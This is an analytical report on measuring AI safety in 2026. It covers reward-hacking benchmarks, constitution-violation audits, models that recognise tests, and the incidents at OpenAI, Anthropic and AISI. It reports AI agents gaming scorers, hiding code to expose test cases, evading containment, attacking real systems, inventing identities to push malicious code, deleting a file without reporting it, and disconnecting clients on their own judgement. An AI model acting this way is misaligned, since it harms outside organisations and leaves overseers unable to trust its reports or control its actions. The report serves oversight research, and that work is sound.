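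Task design also affects the rate of cheating. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) tested 13 models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and DeepSeek on tasks with natural opportunities for shortcuts, such as skipping a check or tampering with the scoring. Closing some of these opportunities cut cheating by 5.7 percentage points, or 87.7 per cent, which implies that the rate fell from about 6.5 per cent to 0.8 per cent. The models were no less successful at the tasks. Changing the test environment alone therefore reduced cheating by almost as much as the gap between the best and worst models in AISI's study.

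A company that uses AI agents could make the same kind of change to its own systems, whichever developer made the model. Rates from different tests are therefore not comparable in a study of developers. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* also reports that models with almost no cheating on standard tasks cheated more on harder versions. Training may suppress cheating only when the model can find an honest solution, so an easy test could make a model look more reliable than it would be on difficult work.

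### Differences between models from one company

Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, launched in December 2026, covers more developers. Its test of cheating, which Gray Swan calls reward hacking, runs 20 models through 25 scenarios and averages the results. According to *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026), the scenarios take place in 11 simulated environments, with five repeats of each variant. In one scenario, a model that had to free up storage space deleted a large file that another team was still using, and did not report it.

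The table combines figures from Gray Swan and Faisal with two from Eastmoney's *AI 作弊率测试出炉* (2026), a Chinese news report on the same results.

| Developer | Model | Cheating rate |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| OpenAI | GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
| Anthropic | Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 5 | 14.1% |
| Google | Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
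| Google | Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| Google | Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |
| xAI | Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |

The company matters to some extent, since OpenAI and Anthropic made all seven models with the lowest cheating rates. But Google's rates range from 8.0 per cent for Gemini 4 Neon, about 4 points from Claude Fable 5.2, to 62.8 per cent for Gemini 3.8 Flash. Gemini 3.8 Flash belongs to an earlier generation, so Google may have improved its training in between. Such an improvement cannot explain why Gemini 4 Hydrogen cheated more than twice as often as Gemini 4 Neon, because Gray Swan's reports date the two only six days apart.

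Averaging does not fix the problem either, because the result depends on how the models are weighted. Google's rate is 8.0 per cent if only its newest model counts and 29.8 per cent if the three models in the table count equally. Models could also be weighted by how much people use them. If Gemini 3.8 Flash handled 80 per cent of the work and Gemini 4 Neon the rest, the average would be 51.8 per cent. With the shares reversed, it would be 19.0 per cent. Weighting by use is best for estimating harm, but the newest model's rate is a better guide to what the company does now.

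The companies' ranking also changed between tests. Anthropic's models cheated less than OpenAI's in AISI's study in July, and OpenAI's best models cheated less than Anthropic's in Gray Swan's results in December. Both results can be right, because the models and tasks were different. In September, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) reported that GPT-6 Astra made forbidden attacks more often than GPT-5.5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. AISI had switched off the filters that normally block such attacks, so its result describes the model's own tendencies, not the protection a customer would get. GPT-6 Astra's successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, had the lowest cheating rate of any model on Gray Swan's test.

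A researcher who chose OpenAI or Anthropic as a positive deviant based on any one of these tests might have chosen differently a few months later. The ranking also depends on which danger is tested. In an indirect prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions for an AI agent in material it will read, such as a web page. Eastmoney reports that two Gemini 4 models resisted these attacks best, with attackers succeeding 2.3 and 2.5 per cent of the time, compared with 94.3 per cent for an Nvidia model. A researcher studying this danger might therefore start by examining what Google does well.

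#### The model as the unit of study

It may be better to look for unusually safe models and ask what the developer did differently for each. A researcher could compare Gemini 4 Neon with Gemini 4 Hydrogen, or Claude Opus 5.5 with Claude Opus 5, which are 10 points apart in Gray Swan's figures. Each pair comes from one company, with the same senior managers, published policies and access to money, so these cannot explain the difference. That leaves more specific causes, such as how long the developer trained the model, which tests it used to detect cheating and whether it delayed the release to fix the problems it found.

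Another reason to look at individual models, according to AISI, is that companies choose which systems get their most advanced safeguards. A cheaper or less capable model may get weaker safeguards because its developer thinks it poses less risk. The practice worth studying would then be how the company makes that choice.

This approach has its own problems. Models from one company often share data, staff and training methods, so 20 models do not amount to 20 independent cases. Many of the differences between models could also be due to chance. Faisal reports a plausible range of 1.2 to 7.8 per cent for Claude Opus 5.5, and the top of that range is just below Gemini 4 Neon's 8.0 per cent. Studying company-wide causes, such as whether senior managers will accept a delay, still requires comparing companies, because a comparison within one company leaves them out.

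Gray Swan also sells private evaluations to developers. It pays for its public tests itself and has a written policy on conflicts of interest, but its customers may know more than other developers about what it tests for.

### Violations of Anthropic's constitution

Anthropic provides the clearest example of models' behaviour changing along with their developer's practices. The company wrote a constitution of about 30,000 words describing how its Claude models should behave, and uses it in training. An independent audit turned the constitution into 205 testable rules. An AI agent then played a difficult user or customer in long conversations designed to make each model break a rule, and a second check confirmed or rejected the apparent violations.

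| Model | Special training on the constitution | Conversations with a violation |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | No | 15.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | No | 7.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Yes | 4.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Yes | 2.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Yes | 2.0% |

The constitution can explain at most part of the 13-point fall in violations between Sonnet 4 and Sonnet 4.6. Violations fell by 7.7 points, or about half, between Sonnet 4 and Sonnet 4.5, before Anthropic began the special training. Anthropic had also made many other improvements to the later stages of training, which may have continued to help after it introduced the constitution. The models also became more capable, which could make them better at applying a long and complicated set of rules.

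OpenAI's models also improved on OpenAI's own published rules, with violations falling from 11.7 per cent for GPT-4o to 5.1 per cent for GPT-5 and 3.6 per cent for GPT-5.2. OpenAI also trains its models on its rules, but in a different way. The similar trend suggests that the improvement may come from careful training towards any clear set of rules, and not from something particular to Anthropic's constitution. The researchers who ran the audit concluded that Anthropic can train a model to have a complex set of traits, but they did not conclude that the special training was the cause.

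The counts behind these percentages are small. Sonnet 4.6 had four violations in 205 conversations and Sonnet 4.5 had 15, a difference that is hard to attribute to chance. Opus 4.6 had seven in 238 and Opus 4.5 had nine in 204, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The researchers mostly tested each rule once because of the cost, and a different search method found violations that the audit had missed. The agent that ran the conversations and the model that checked the results were both versions of Claude, so they may have shared some blind spots with the models they were judging.

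Comparing companies on one company's rules is also unfair. GPT-5.2 broke Anthropic's rules in 15.0 per cent of conversations, as often as Sonnet 4, but did much better on OpenAI's rules. The 3.6 per cent figure applies only when GPT-5.2 reasons at medium length before answering. With less reasoning, the rate was 7.1 per cent. A model can behave differently depending on its settings, although this difference could be chance, since it is 14 violations against seven.

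A model that rarely commits violations can still commit serious ones. In one simulation, Opus 4.6 was monitoring a company's network at night and mistook a routine backup for an attack. After trying for three minutes to reach a human, it disconnected 2,400 clients. The audit rated the worst violation by Opus 4.6 at nine out of ten for severity and the worst by Sonnet 4.6 at six, although their overall violation rates were similar. The worst result may matter more than the average when a single failure could be catastrophic.

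Anthropic could find out how much the constitution contributes by repeating part of a model's training without it, then giving both versions to testers who do not know which is which. Researchers cannot compare a hospital with a copy of itself that lacks monthly meetings with ambulance staff. Experiments on models would let them test a practice without needing hundreds of organizations to compare, though such experiments are expensive for the largest models, and developers rarely have a reason to publish the results.

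### Models that recognize a test

All these results could mislead if models behave better when they suspect they are being tested. AISI notes that models can sometimes tell a test from ordinary use. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026), a review by MIRI, a nonprofit that studies the risks of advanced AI, cites an Anthropic report on signs that Claude Opus 4.6 recognized an evaluation of its web research.

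Suppose that two models both cheat on 10 per cent of real tasks, and that neither cheats when it recognizes a test. If the first recognizes 20 per cent of tests and the second recognizes 80 per cent, their measured rates of cheating will be 8 per cent and 2 per cent. The second model would look four times as safe, and a researcher might look for the practice that made it safer, even though both models cheat equally often on real tasks. A developer could unintentionally produce a model like the second by rewarding good behaviour in training exercises that resemble the tests. Gray Swan keeps its test questions private so that developers cannot train on them, but a model might still recognize a test by its style.

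The tests could also overstate how often models cheat in real use. AISI openly asks models to hack into something in its security tasks, and a model that recognizes an exercise may assume that no real person can be hurt and treat the rules less seriously. Nobody can correct the published rates without knowing which effect is stronger in each model.

Researchers can look in a model's written reasoning for signs that it suspects a test, and compare runs with and without them. This will miss many cases, because models often leave relevant thoughts out. The Decoder reports that in 40 per cent of GPT-5.6 Sol's cheating cases, its reasoning showed no sign of the forbidden action. A better method is to give a model the same task in more and less realistic settings. If it cheats more often as the setting becomes more realistic, the ordinary test probably understates its cheating rate.

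The most direct check would be to compare each model's rate in tests with its rate in ordinary use, using the same detection method for both. Developers have the needed records, but privacy rules and customer contracts limit what they can share. An outside researcher could give each developer the detection method to run on its own records, and an auditor could check a random sample of the results.

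## The 2026 security incidents at OpenAI, Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute

In 2026, AI agents attacked the computers of real organizations while developers and evaluators were testing them. OpenAI, Anthropic and AISI each published an account, which gives AI the start of an accident record. The accounts show a lot about how each organization responded, but they are a poor guide to which is safest.

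### What happened

In each case, testers were measuring how well AI models can hack. They had switched off the filters that block hacking in the public versions to see what the models could do without them.

OpenAI's agents were taking a test called ExploitGym in an environment that should have kept them off the internet and apart from each other. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 of them communicated through an improvised message board, and that about 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The agents broke into parts of Hugging Face's main systems between 11 and 13 July. Many of the test's tasks had no legitimate solution, and the agents seem to have been trying mostly to learn how the automated scorer worked so they could fool it.

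Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) disclosed three incidents on 30 July, and the company added a fourth in September. All four happened in tests built by the same outside partner. The instructions told the models they had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left it open, and they gained unauthorized access to real systems. In the incident that most concerns Anthropic, Claude Mythos 5 published malicious software that 15 real systems installed.

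AISI had left internet access open on purpose. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organizations in 10 of 122 runs. In the worst case, an agent invented several online identities to persuade the maintainer of a public software project to accept malicious code. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

### How the three organizations responded

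The table draws on the organizations' own accounts.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic | AISI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filters against hacking | Off | Off | Off |
| Internet access | Blocked, but agents got past the controls | Open by mistake | Open on purpose |
| Earliest warning that staff noticed | Late May | None before the July search | None before the July alert |
| Who found the problem | Hugging Face noticed the attack; OpenAI traced it to its own agents | Anthropic, by searching old records | AISI's general security monitoring |
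| From harmful activity to discovery | 8 days | Up to about 7 months | Up to 3 days |
| From discovery to public disclosure | 2 days | 6 days for three incidents; the fourth followed in September | 7 days |
| Outside review | METR and Redwood Research, published in August | METR, under a signed agreement | METR, planned |

All three organizations ran the tests without the filters, and none had monitoring that caught the behaviour as it happened. These shared weaknesses may help explain why all three had incidents, but they cannot explain why the organizations responded differently.

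OpenAI had the most warnings. It reports that in late May an internal team saw agents using a message board and reaching the internet. On 27 June a security alert led staff to the board, and on-call staff advised that the test did not need to stop. A week later the agents overloaded the system that hosted the board, and investigators found that the agents had taken control of it. Axios' *OpenAI says its AI agents breached its own systems before Hugging Face* (2026) recounts that OpenAI made repairs and resumed its hacking tests on 7 July, believing it had fixed the problem. Agents reached the internet again the next day.

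AISI, by contrast, stopped every run within an hour of its alert on 28 July. The alert was very different from OpenAI's in June, so the comparison does not show that AISI escalates problems faster. OpenAI's June alert concerned suspicious activity inside its own research systems, while AISI's staff quickly found that an agent had submitted malicious code to a real project. When OpenAI received another alert on 19 July, it also stopped the active tests soon after investigating. The documents establish that OpenAI let a test continue after a warning, but it is only an inference that AISI would have stopped the same test.

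AISI also had a public warning, since OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack on 21 July. AISI's agents still had open internet access when they began their unsanctioned actions on 25 July. AISI acknowledges that it had judged open access acceptable for earlier models and did not revisit that judgement quickly enough.

Anthropic took longest to discover its incidents and then searched most widely. Two days after OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic began reviewing 141,006 test runs, and by the next day it had found three incidents. In August, staff assembling records for METR came across runs that the review had missed, which contained a fourth incident, from January. Anthropic then searched about 481 million records of its models' activity and found the same four incidents and no others as severe. The two affected organizations that it had reached by the end of July had not noticed anything.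 Anthropic writes that OpenAI's disclosure prompted the review. This suggests that the incidents would otherwise have stayed hidden for longer.

The speed of disclosure is also hard to compare. OpenAI went public two days after the July alert, but Hugging Face had already announced the attack and was looking for the culprit, so OpenAI had little to gain from silence. OpenAI disclosed the earlier warnings in stages, at a conference in early August and in a technical report on 26 August. Anthropic disclosed incidents that its victims had not detected, which is better evidence of candour. But disclosure can have other motives. The law firm Pinsent Masons notes that some commentators wondered whether the incidents were a stunt to show off powerful new models.

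An early account can also be wrong about the cause. In July, Anthropic attributed its incidents mainly to the faulty set-up, because the models had repeatedly said they were in a simulation. By September, it had concluded that the models' reasoning was biased towards that belief despite considerable evidence against it, and that they had behaved recklessly. A researcher who relied on the July account would have looked for practices that prevent configuration mistakes and might have overlooked how Anthropic trains its models.

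### What METR could and could not check

METR's investigation is the main independent evidence about any of these incidents. Two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI. They examined more than 70,000 messages and files from the message board, and about 1,300 records of individual agents' actions and reasoning. METR took no payment, though it used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models for the analysis.

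OpenAI set the dates the investigation covered, and OpenAI and METR agreed on seven questions about what the agents did and why. The questions did not cover how well OpenAI's safeguards worked, how well it investigated the incident or whether its planned remedies were adequate. METR could not run the model responsible for about 95 per cent of the activity, because OpenAI had closed off access to it. There was also far too much material for people to read, so METR relied heavily on agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, another model that had taken part in the attack. METR found that these agents made mistakes and tended to adopt the perspective of the agents they were reviewing.

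OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the report except the general scope and terms of the work. METR states that nothing important to its conclusions was removed, except where the report notes otherwise. It also acknowledges that, while drafting, it was aware that developers might stop inviting outside investigators, and that this affected some of its judgements. METR stands by its conclusions, but investigators who depend on developers for future invitations have a reason to soften their criticism.

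METR therefore provides good evidence about the agents but very little about OpenAI's practices. The evidence for the decision to continue in June is OpenAI's own account, which METR did not set out to confirm. The account is believable on this point because a company has less reason to invent a missed warning than a prompt response, though it could still leave out worse missed warnings.

Anthropic's agreement with METR is broader. It gives METR at least eight weeks, records from outside the period of the incidents, and permission to hear confidential information from staff. If METR finds more problems at Anthropic than it found at OpenAI, the wider access could be the reason.

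### Problems with counting incidents

The accounts count incidents in different units. The attack on Hugging Face could count as one incident or as 700 agents misbehaving. Anthropic had four incidents in seven runs. AISI's case could count as one incident, ten runs or 19 actions. It is also unclear whether to attribute those actions to AISI, which designed and ran the test, or to the developers of the models that took them. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of the actions and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two.

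A rate also needs a denominator, the number of occasions on which an incident could have happened. AISI's report and Anthropic's accounts both give one, although *Deviant Machines* (Lemieux and Abouzeid, 2026), which examined 18 incidents from 2026, states that only AISI's report does. AISI found unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs (8.2 per cent), and Anthropic's first search found unauthorized access in 6 of 141,006 runs (0.004 per cent). The two denominators are not comparable, but taken at face value, AISI's rate is about 1,900 times Anthropic's.

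That ratio is almost no evidence of which organization is more careful. AISI gave every agent internet access and a hard challenge, and included failed attempts in its count. Anthropic searched all the runs in which a model could have reached the internet, whatever the task, and counted only successful break-ins. For OpenAI, METR gives only a rough total of "tens of thousands" of agents. If that means between 20,000 and 90,000, roughly 1 to 4 per cent attacked Hugging Face.

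Rates are easier to compare within one test. In AISI's test, Claude Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in 9 of 43 runs (21 per cent) and GPT-5.6 Sol in 1 of 35 (3 per cent). If the runs were independent, a gap this large would arise by chance only about 2 per cent of the time. But one agent left accounts and instructions online that later agents found and used, so several of the nine runs may stem from a single event. The other five models took no unsanctioned actions in a combined 44 runs, which, by the rule of three, is compatible with a true rate as high as nearly 7 per cent.

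Counting hours of agent activity would often be better than counting runs. The runs in Anthropic's incidents each involved between 10 and 34 hours of work, which gives a model far more opportunity to go wrong than a ten-minute task. Suppose two developers each have one incident in 1,000 runs, but the first developer's runs average one hour and the second's average 30. The first developer's incident rate per agent-hour is then 30 times the second's.

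### Safety grades and incident records

Anthropic and OpenAI led the Summer 2026 AI Safety Index, which used evidence up to 3 June. By then, at least two of Anthropic's incidents had happened and OpenAI's agents had reached the internet. The reviewers could not have known about these events, and Anthropic did not yet know about its own incidents.

One interpretation is that good grades do not predict good outcomes. Another is that the leading companies do riskier work, and a third is that they find and report more of their incidents. These explanations can all be partly true, because the number of incidents on the public record depends on four things:

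Reported incidents = agent-hours × incidents per agent-hour × share detected × share disclosed

Only the rate of incidents per agent-hour, adjusted for how dangerous the work is, measures how safely a developer works. Suppose one developer runs a million agent-hours of hacking tests with two incidents per 100,000 hours, detects 80 per cent of them and discloses all those it detects. It will report 16 incidents. Another developer runs 200,000 agent-hours with ten incidents per 100,000, detects a quarter of them and discloses one in five of those it detects. It will report one incident, although its incident rate is five times as high.

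The incidents are some evidence that the grades missed something important. The index gives credit for published policies and for testing whether models are dangerous, but these incidents came from weaknesses in how organizations contained the tests. Lemieux and Abouzeid note that all three organizations ran their tests without the safeguards they would expect in a finished product. A company could have a detailed safety framework and a poorly secured test environment. However, there are no comparable records from the companies with low grades, so nobody can say whether they would have done better or worse.

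The case for greater exposure is stronger. Only an organization that tests capable models for hacking can have this kind of accident. A developer that skipped the tests would avoid these incidents but get a worse grade on the index, and its customers might later discover what the model can do. This explanation also fits AISI, which has no products to release but had an incident when it ran some of the same models without filters.

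Developers also differ in what they detect and disclose, so a lack of reported incidents is weak evidence that a developer had none. Anthropic's record would have looked clean in June because it had not yet searched for incidents. Meta, which ranked fourth in the index, has also disclosed that its models hacked real systems during testing, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). The Decoder reports that METR had already documented dozens more cases of agents misbehaving across all the major AI companies.

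The incidents show that a company with a high grade can still have a serious containment failure, but they do not justify concluding that Anthropic and OpenAI are less safe than companies with lower grades.

#### Data that would separate the explanations

Each developer would have to publish how many agent-hours it ran, broken down by task type, model capability, whether filters were on and whether the agents had internet access. If greater exposure explains the leaders' incidents, their incident rates should be similar to other developers' rates for similar work.

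An outsider could measure detection by planting harmless imitations of an incident in each developer's records and counting how many its monitors find. Independent searches of the same records would also help. Anthropic's first search found three incidents and its second found the same three plus one more, so the first found 75 per cent of the known total. The true share could be lower, because both searches used Claude and could have missed the same incidents. Anthropic found that one of its new monitors would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because the model's reasoning led the monitor to conclude that everything was simulated.

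Running the same search at every developer would reduce differences in detection and disclosure. If a company with no reported incidents turned out to have as many as Anthropic, that would mean it had missed them or not disclosed them. To show that its rate was lower than Anthropic's 6 in 141,006, a company would have to find no incidents in about 70,000 comparable runs. Four of Anthropic's six runs involved attacks on the same organization, and if these count as one event, the company would need about 141,000 runs. If the index's leaders still had as many incidents as other companies after these adjustments, that would be good evidence that the index measures the wrong things.

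Legally required reports may not provide the data. California requires developers to report critical safety incidents, usually within 15 days, but Lemieux and Abouzeid read the law's definition as excluding nearly all the incidents they studied. For example, the part on deceptive models doesn't cover deception during a test designed to elicit it. Outsiders can also check public traces. Lemieux and Abouzeid describe how Transluce, an independent laboratory, used a public web-scanning service to find agents probing data providers for weaknesses as early as March, which didn't require a developer's permission.

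### Learning from failures

Accident investigators work backwards from a failure. Their approach suits these incidents better than a positive deviance study, which starts from successes, because there is a detailed record of what went wrong and no verified record of an organization that did the same work safely.

In accident research, the normalization of deviance is the process by which an unsafe practice comes to seem normal because nothing has yet gone wrong. The sociologist Diane Vaughan developed the idea in her study of the space shuttle Challenger, which broke apart in 1986, killing its crew of seven. For years, engineers had recorded erosion of the seals in the shuttle's booster rockets, and each safe flight made the erosion look more acceptable. The night before the launch, engineers warned that the seals could fail in the cold, but by then people who wanted a delay had to prove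 that flying was unsafe. Vaughan found that the managers who approved the launch were competent and sincerely believed it was safe.

*The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* argues that AI developers are drifting in a similar way. They face intense pressure to release models, and each release without a disaster makes the next one easier to approve. Safety staff may know about a problem but be unable to reach or influence the people who make the decisions. Developers also set and enforce many of the rules meant to restrain them. The paper draws these mechanisms from Challenger, Three Mile Island and the crashes of two Boeing 737 MAX airliners, and acknowledges that such cases cannot show how often drift ends in failure.

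Normalization, in which people repeatedly see a warning and come to accept it, fits only parts of the 2026 record. AISI kept allowing open internet access after models had become much more capable. OpenAI let a test continue in June and resumed testing in July after what it thought was a repair. But OpenAI reports that the leaders responsible for incident response did not grasp the significance of the message board, which suggests that they may never have had the chance to accept the risk. Anthropic did not know that its test environment was open, so its staff cannot have grown used to it.

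Lemieux and Abouzeid treat normalization as a hypothesis because a single episode at each organization cannot establish a pattern of repeated acceptance. Nobody has published a long enough history of decisions to test for one. The best evidence would be a log of earlier alerts and what staff did about each. If on-call staff stopped nine out of ten suspicious runs in January but only two out of ten similar ones in June, standards had probably slipped.

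Such a log would also guard against hindsight bias by recording the false alarms, which investigators need to examine alongside the alert that mattered. The June alert looks like an obvious reason to stop the run because readers know what happened in July. If OpenAI's staff handled 500 similar alerts that year and 499 led to nothing, letting the run continue was a more understandable decision, though perhaps still the wrong one.

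One incident was enough to show that OpenAI's controls would not reliably keep agents isolated. Years without an incident would not have proved that the controls worked, because the agents might not have tried hard enough to get out. Investigators can also trace the events that led to a failure and identify points at which someone could have stopped it. They are much less able to show which of several possible changes would work best, or whether anyone could sustain that change under ordinary pressure. A success under similar conditions is better evidence that a practice is workable.

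Apparent successes need the same scrutiny. In one of Anthropic's incidents, an experimental model identified its target as real and stopped attacking. In July, Anthropic cited this among its reasons for "cautious optimism". The company later restarted the model from various points in the record to see what else it might have done, and in most of these reruns the model continued the attack. The original outcome may have been luck, and a researcher who had treated this model as a positive deviant would have been trying to explain behavior that it did not reliably show.

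Anthropic also rebuilt the Mythos 5 incident as a simulation and tested other models in it. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in about 80 per cent of runs, and two newer models did so in about 30 per cent. The newer models did this only after correctly stating that they were in a simulation, so they might behave better or worse on the real internet. The simulation still allows models to be compared under the same conditions.

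AISI could make another useful comparison, because it already restricted internet access tightly in all its other evaluations and is now auditing past ones for similar behaviour. If the same models had equally hard tasks in those evaluations and took no comparable actions, the restrictions would be a likely reason, since the staff and organization were the same.

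## What would make an AI safety evaluator unusually good

An evaluator does its job well if its findings are correct, arrive before the decision they concern, and lead someone to act. Missed dangers are the hardest failures to count because they stay hidden until somebody runs into them. An evaluator that has cleared ten models may have been right about all of them or missed a danger in each. It could avoid missing any by calling every model dangerous, so its false alarms matter too.

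### METR's three answers for GPT-5.6 Sol

METR often expresses a model's ability as a 50 per cent time horizon, the length of task that the model can complete half the time. METR measures length by the time a person would need, not the time the model takes. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* describes the test as more than 100 coding tasks that take people between a few minutes and a day. Models usually succeed less often on longer tasks, so METR fits a curve to the results and finds the length at which the predicted success rate is 50 per cent.

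METR (2026) detected more cheating in OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model it had run with the same harness, the software that lets a model use tools and work through many steps. METR counts it as cheating when a model exploits a bug in the test or uses a forbidden strategy. In one task, Sol hid code in its early submissions to reveal the tests that METR would use to score it. In another, it extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer. METR calculated Sol's time horizon in three ways.

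| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95 per cent confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | More than 270 hours | Not given |

Suppose a model makes ten attempts at 16-hour tasks. It cheats in four, and of the other six, three succeed and three fail. The success rate is 30 per cent if cheating counts as failure, 70 per cent if it counts as success, and 50 per cent if the evaluator leaves those attempts out. Judged on these tasks alone, the time horizon is respectively below 16 hours, above 16 hours or exactly 16 hours, although the model's behaviour is the same in each case.

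All three methods have a weakness. Counting cheating as failure underestimates a model that could have solved the task honestly, while counting it as success credits the model for work it didn't do. Leaving it out removed all the data for several of METR's most informative long tasks. METR does not consider any of the three figures robust. According to Transformer, the 11.3-hour figure put Sol roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and behind Claude Mythos, so the scoring method determines whether Sol looks ordinary or exceptional.

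METR still concluded that Sol was not far ahead of other leading models and could not fully automate AI research. It based this on the long-term trend and on other test scores that OpenAI had supplied. The conclusion could therefore be right even if all three estimates are wrong, but it depends partly on evidence from the company whose model METR was testing.

Checking for cheating had changed an earlier result. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) reports that METR's estimate for GPT-5.4 fell from about 13 hours to about 6 after people reviewed the successes and disqualified those that came from cheating. An evaluator that skipped this review would have published the higher figure.

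### Possible outcome measures

If evaluators test the same model independently and agree, they are more likely to be right, though agreement can mislead if they use the same flawed benchmark. METR and AISI both tested Sol for cheating. METR found the highest rate it had detected with the harness it used, but in AISI's hacking tests Sol cheated no more often than the older GPT-5.4. Both results can be correct if, as METR believes, prompts and the exact wording of instructions affect how often a model cheats.

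The overlap between two evaluators' findings can help estimate what both missed. Suppose one evaluator finds 20 flaws in a model, another finds 15, and 10 of the flaws are the same. The first evaluator found 10 of the second's 15, or two thirds. If it found two thirds of all the flaws, the model has about 30. Together the evaluators found 25, which leaves about 5. Ecologists estimate the size of animal populations in a similar way. The method assumes that the searches are independent, so if both evaluators tend to find the obvious flaws, it will underestimate how many remain.

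A more direct measure is the number of serious problems that emerge after an evaluator's favourable judgement. On 26 June 2026, METR called it reassuring that OpenAI had detected and reported Sol's misbehaviour, since this suggested that the company would detect worse tendencies too. The next day, OpenAI let a test continue despite the June alert, and the attack on Hugging Face followed in July. Although METR had warned that Sol cheated and concealed misbehaviour, and a different model was responsible for most of the attack, the episode counts partly against METR's judgement because OpenAI noticed the behaviour without recognizing how serious it was. Counting later problems alone would be unfair to evaluators that test the most capable and widely used models, because more people look for flaws in those models.

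Anyone can check an evaluator's forecasts against events. After testing GPT-5, METR predicted that further small improvements to similar models were unlikely to create a risk of automated AI research or of models copying themselves without permission. It later tested a successor, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, estimated its time horizon at 2 hours 42 minutes, and judged the model a low-risk improvement in line with the trend. Returning to an old forecast is good practice, but this was an easy test, because the plausible range for the time horizon, 75 to 350 minutes, would fit many trends, and METR checked the forecast against its own measurements.

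Forecasts that state probabilities are easier to compare. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Lower scores are better. If two evaluators put the chance of a catastrophe at 1 per cent and 10 per cent, and nothing happens, they score 0.0001 and 0.01. The first evaluator scores better even if 10 per cent was the more accurate estimate. Forecasts of more common events, such as whether someone will publish a universal jailbreak within 90 days of a release, would reveal good forecasters much sooner.

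Another evaluator should be able to repeat a test and get a similar result. *Frontier AI Auditing* reports that this is often difficult because evaluators use private prompts and undocumented settings, and developers sometimes change a model without notice. Results also depend on the computing budget. OpenAI cites an AISI hacking test in which raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens, the units of text that a model processes, improved performance by up to 59 per cent. Performance was still rising at the highest budget, so the result was a lower bound on the model's ability.

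A reproducible result can still be wrong. A second team that repeated METR's test of Sol and counted cheating as success would probably also get a very high figure. Reproducibility can also conflict with test security. SecureBio, which tests models for biological risks, keeps some tasks entirely private and checks whether models do better on the others, a sign that those may have leaked. This makes its results more trustworthy but prevents outsiders from fully reproducing them.

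The changes a developer makes because of a finding are the best evidence that the finding was useful. *Frontier AI Auditing* cites pre-release testing by AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which found safety problems that developers then fixed. OpenAI's *Helping build shared standards for advanced AI* also credits the two institutes with "concrete improvements in our systems". But developers have a reason to advertise such cooperation. Counting changes also gives trivial repairs the same weight as important ones, and an evaluator would score poorly if it correctly found a model safe or if the developer ignored its warnings. It would be fairer to compare evaluators working with the same developer by the share of their serious findings that the developer fixed, with a retest to confirm each repair.

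An evaluator's record should include any harm its own tests cause, as AISI's did in July. After incidents in outside evaluations, OpenAI announced a review of how it and its testers agree on isolation, monitoring and the conditions for stopping a test.

### Access, time and freedom to publish

Evaluators work under very different conditions. According to *Frontier AI Auditing*, in January 2026 most had no more access than an ordinary user. Those that could test a model before release seldom had more than a few weeks, and often had only days. The paper puts METR's staff at about 21 to 50 and that of Apollo Research, which specializes in deception by AI models, at about 15 to 20. AISI reports more than 100 technical staff and £66 million a year. If AISI found more flaws than Apollo, its size alone could explain the difference. Many evaluators also specialize in different dangers, so researchers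 can compare few of them directly.

Access to a model's reasoning can change how an evaluator interprets a result. Apollo tested whether GPT-5.5 would deliberately do badly when it understood that a high score might block its release or lead developers to remove some of its knowledge. The model answered correctly, but OpenAI reports that its reasoning showed at least moderate signs of recognizing an alignment test in 52 per cent of these runs and none of the control runs. The correct answers are therefore weaker evidence of how it would behave outside a test. OpenAI has given METR and Apollo access to reasoning since GPT-5, but AISI lacked full access for GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5.

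AISI reads transcripts by hand for all the capability evaluations it publishes. As far as it knows, no model has cheated successfully in those results, but its staff could have missed something. AISI warns that pressure to keep up with faster releases may leave evaluators too little time for such checks. Even a careful evaluator may produce unreliable results if a developer allows it only a few days.

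Evaluators also differ in how freely they can publish. OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve METR's report on Sol. METR had an informal understanding that the team would check only for confidential information, and the review did not change METR's conclusions. But OpenAI had the legal right to block conclusions about risk that depended on non-public information, and METR cautions the public against relying on the evaluation as formal oversight. SecureBio lets developers identify confidential business information but does not let them remove unfavourable results. Someone who studies only published reports could think an evaluator missed something that a developer had stopped it from publishing.

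### Standards for third-party evaluation

Eight organizations, including METR, SecureBio and the research laboratory Transluce, founded the AI Evaluator Forum in December 2025 to agree on common standards. Its first standard, AEF-1, covers access, conflicts of interest, control over the analysis, openness about methods and the protection of sensitive information. To meet it, SecureBio refuses funding that depends on its results, names the model versions it tested, and states when its access was insufficient. An evaluator could follow all of these procedures and still miss a dangerous flaw.

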